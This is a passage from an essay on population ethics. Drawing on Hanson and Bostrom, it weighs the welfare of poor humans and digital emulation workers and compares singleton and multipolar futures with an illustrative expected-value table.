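Surveys of humans give some evidence. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concludes from survey answers that poor people do not share the romantic view that people with very little may enjoy their lives as much as the rich, or more. In studies Bostrom cites in his 2014 book, most people worldwide call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and people in richer countries are modestly happier.

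These results show that income matters, but not at what level of wellbeing a life is neutral. The Happier Lives Institute compares ways of helping people by their effects on self-reported happiness and life satisfaction. To compare improving a life with saving or creating one, a researcher also has to choose a neutral point, and serious proposals range from 0 to 5 on a 0–10 scale. Suppose people in a poor country rate their lives at 4 on average. On the total view, adding more such lives makes the world better if the neutral point is 2 and worse if it is 5.

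A more direct method would be to ask poor people whether they want to live longer under the same conditions. Most would presumably say yes, which would be evidence that they consider their lives worth living. But evolution would have given people a strong wish to survive even if their lives were bad, and people who have never had much may have learned to expect little.

#### Hanson's case for poor lives

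Most people in history lived near subsistence, and Hanson notes on The Jim Rutt Show that most animals did too. Anyone who thinks subsistence is always below the neutral level must also think that most people who ever lived had lives not worth living. This view is possible, but few historians seem to hold it.

Hanson also argues that poor emulations would be better off than poor humans were. In a discussion included in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the part of Bostrom's book about digital workers, he says emulations would have to work long hours to pay for their hardware but need not feel pain, hunger, cold or sickness. Their surroundings could look luxurious, because virtual ones are cheap. He rejects the comparison with slavery, since most poor people in history were not slaves and did not live like slaves.

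One participant replied that comfort has a limited effect on welfare, and that workers who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who cared only about the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract workers, but thought they could still be luxurious.

More generally, he advises looking at such a future from the point of view of its typical inhabitants. Foragers criticised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers criticised industrial society. People today may likewise reject a way of life that their descendants would defend. He compares them to parents who disown a child over a belief that they might revise if they thought about it. He grants that some people may still want to disown their descendants after studying them carefully.

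But the inhabitants' approval of their lives is weaker evidence when someone has selected them for it. If an employer tries a thousand candidates and copies the one who is happiest to work all day, the copies will say they like their lives, and that may well be true. If the employer instead selects a candidate for saying this, or for never complaining, the copies' answer is very little evidence that they like their lives.

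#### Would consent protect the copies?

Competition could not push lives below the neutral level if everyone, like Hanson's lawyer, refused to let anyone make copies whose lives would not be worth living, and correctly judged which lives those would be.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that this protection could fail because some people don't identify with their copies, and would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copies. Once wages were low, others facing starvation would agree to experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise of no severe pain. Since copies of a few willing people could fill a whole profession, the workforce could be copied from the people who cared least about their copies' welfare. The protection would therefore require a law, or a right for copies to stop.

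#### Would the most efficient work be enjoyable?

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to imagine how we would feel in a digital worker's place, because owners could adjust the worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Workers would then feel whatever made them most productive, so their welfare would depend on which feelings those are.

Most people are at least moderately happy, which suggests that some happiness was useful to our hunter-gatherer ancestors, but it might not be useful to a modified emulation. Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved to be cheerful partly because cheerfulness showed others that they were healthy and successful, which made them more popular. An employer who could inspect a worker's mind would not need that signal. Joyful workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas, and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might produce the best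 results in most jobs.

He does not claim that this would happen. If workers in most jobs are most productive when they are joyfully eager, the emulation economy could be close to paradise. A worker might remember years of successful training, a holiday and a good night's sleep, and then do one day of work he was longing to begin.

The same economy could contain both happy and frightened workers. Suppose 80 per cent of jobs are done best by happy workers, each with a welfare of +1, and 20 per cent by frightened workers, each with a welfare of −5. Total welfare would be negative, because 0.8 × 1 is less than 0.2 × 5. So a finding that most workers would enjoy their jobs would not be enough to show that total welfare would be positive.

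Efficiency also sets some limit on suffering. A cruel ruler might have reason to inflict pain that doesn't increase output, but a firm has no reason to spend money on such pain, or on happiness that doesn't increase output.

#### If nobody is there

The workers might not be conscious at all, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. He adds that even conscious machines might not feel pleasure or pain, because an advanced mind might work better with an explicit list of its goals than with rewards.

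If there is a 50 per cent chance that the workers are conscious, the expected value of the world at 1.1c₀ falls from 24 to 12 per cent of the peak, slightly below the small rich world's 13 per cent. This comparison assumes that the rich are humans or other beings whose consciousness is not in doubt. The same doubt about the workers also halves the expected harm of the world at 0.9c₀, so it is a reason to give the vast poor world less weight whether that world would be good or bad.

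### One set of values or many

A singleton applies one set of values, or one negotiated compromise, to everything it controls, so its outcomes vary more than those of a multipolar world. Suppose that any power left in peace has a 30 per cent chance of using its territory as well as possible, and otherwise wastes it. A singleton would either use all the territory well or waste all of it. A hundred equal and independent powers with strong defences would also use 30 per cent of the territory well on average, but the share would nearly always be between 20 and 40 per cent.

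Someone who wants to maximise expected total welfare should be indifferent between the two. The singleton's greater variance counts against it for people who are averse to risk. It also matters to people who care mainly that a flourishing civilisation exists somewhere, since there is a 70 per cent chance that a singleton won't produce one and almost no chance that all hundred powers will fail to. The hundred powers lose this advantage if they all share the same mistaken values.

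Expected values differ once we allow for competition and the chance of a cruel ruler. The probabilities in the next table are invented. The values are percentages of peak total welfare, mostly from the model above.

| Outcome | Value | Singleton, hopeful odds | Singleton, wary odds | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resources used at 2.7c₀ | 100 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| All resources used at 1.1c₀ | 24 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
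| Small rich population at 100c₀ | 13 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody, or nobody conscious | 0 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| All resources used at 0.9c₀ | −32 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Vast population kept in misery | −100 | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | | **31.5** | **6.5** | **13.6** |
| Standard deviation | | 51 | 45 | 18 |

The singleton is better than the multipolar future under the optimistic odds and worse under the pessimistic ones. Most of the difference comes from the chance of the singleton's best outcome, which falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Under both sets of odds, the singleton's outcomes vary far more than the multipolar ones.

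Raising the neutral level can reverse the second result. If subsistence is more likely to be below c₀ than above it, swapping the 70 and 10 per cent in the last column, the expected value of the multipolar world falls to −20. Even a singleton with wary odds is then better. Someone pessimistic about life at subsistence could therefore prefer a singleton to competition even if they greatly distrusted world rulers.

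The figure of −100 for misery is a guess, and a ruler who wanted to cause suffering might do much worse. At −1,000, a 5 per cent chance of such a ruler would lower the hopeful singleton's value from 31.5 to −13.5. Anyone who thinks extreme suffering could be much worse than ordinary happiness is good therefore has more reason to prevent the worst singletons than to improve typical ones.

The table also treats each outcome as final. Variance is less of a problem if people can abandon a bad result. Suppose a singleton is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, for an expected value of zero. If its subjects had a 50 per cent chance of ending a bad one early enough to reduce the loss to zero, the expected value would rise to 25. They would have no such chance if the singleton could prevent every internal threat.

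Bostrom sees great value in arrangements that would let someone intervene if a competitive world began to go badly, and in giving its inhabitants a way to end their lives if those lives became worse than death. A multipolar world that could still unite later would keep intervention possible. Suppose that a singleton founded today would have the wary odds, and that one founded after a century of preparation would have the hopeful odds. Even if the world had a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse in each year of waiting, the delay would raise the expected value from 6.5 to about 28.5. This assumes that the powers could still unite after a century, and that competition had not changed what they wanted.
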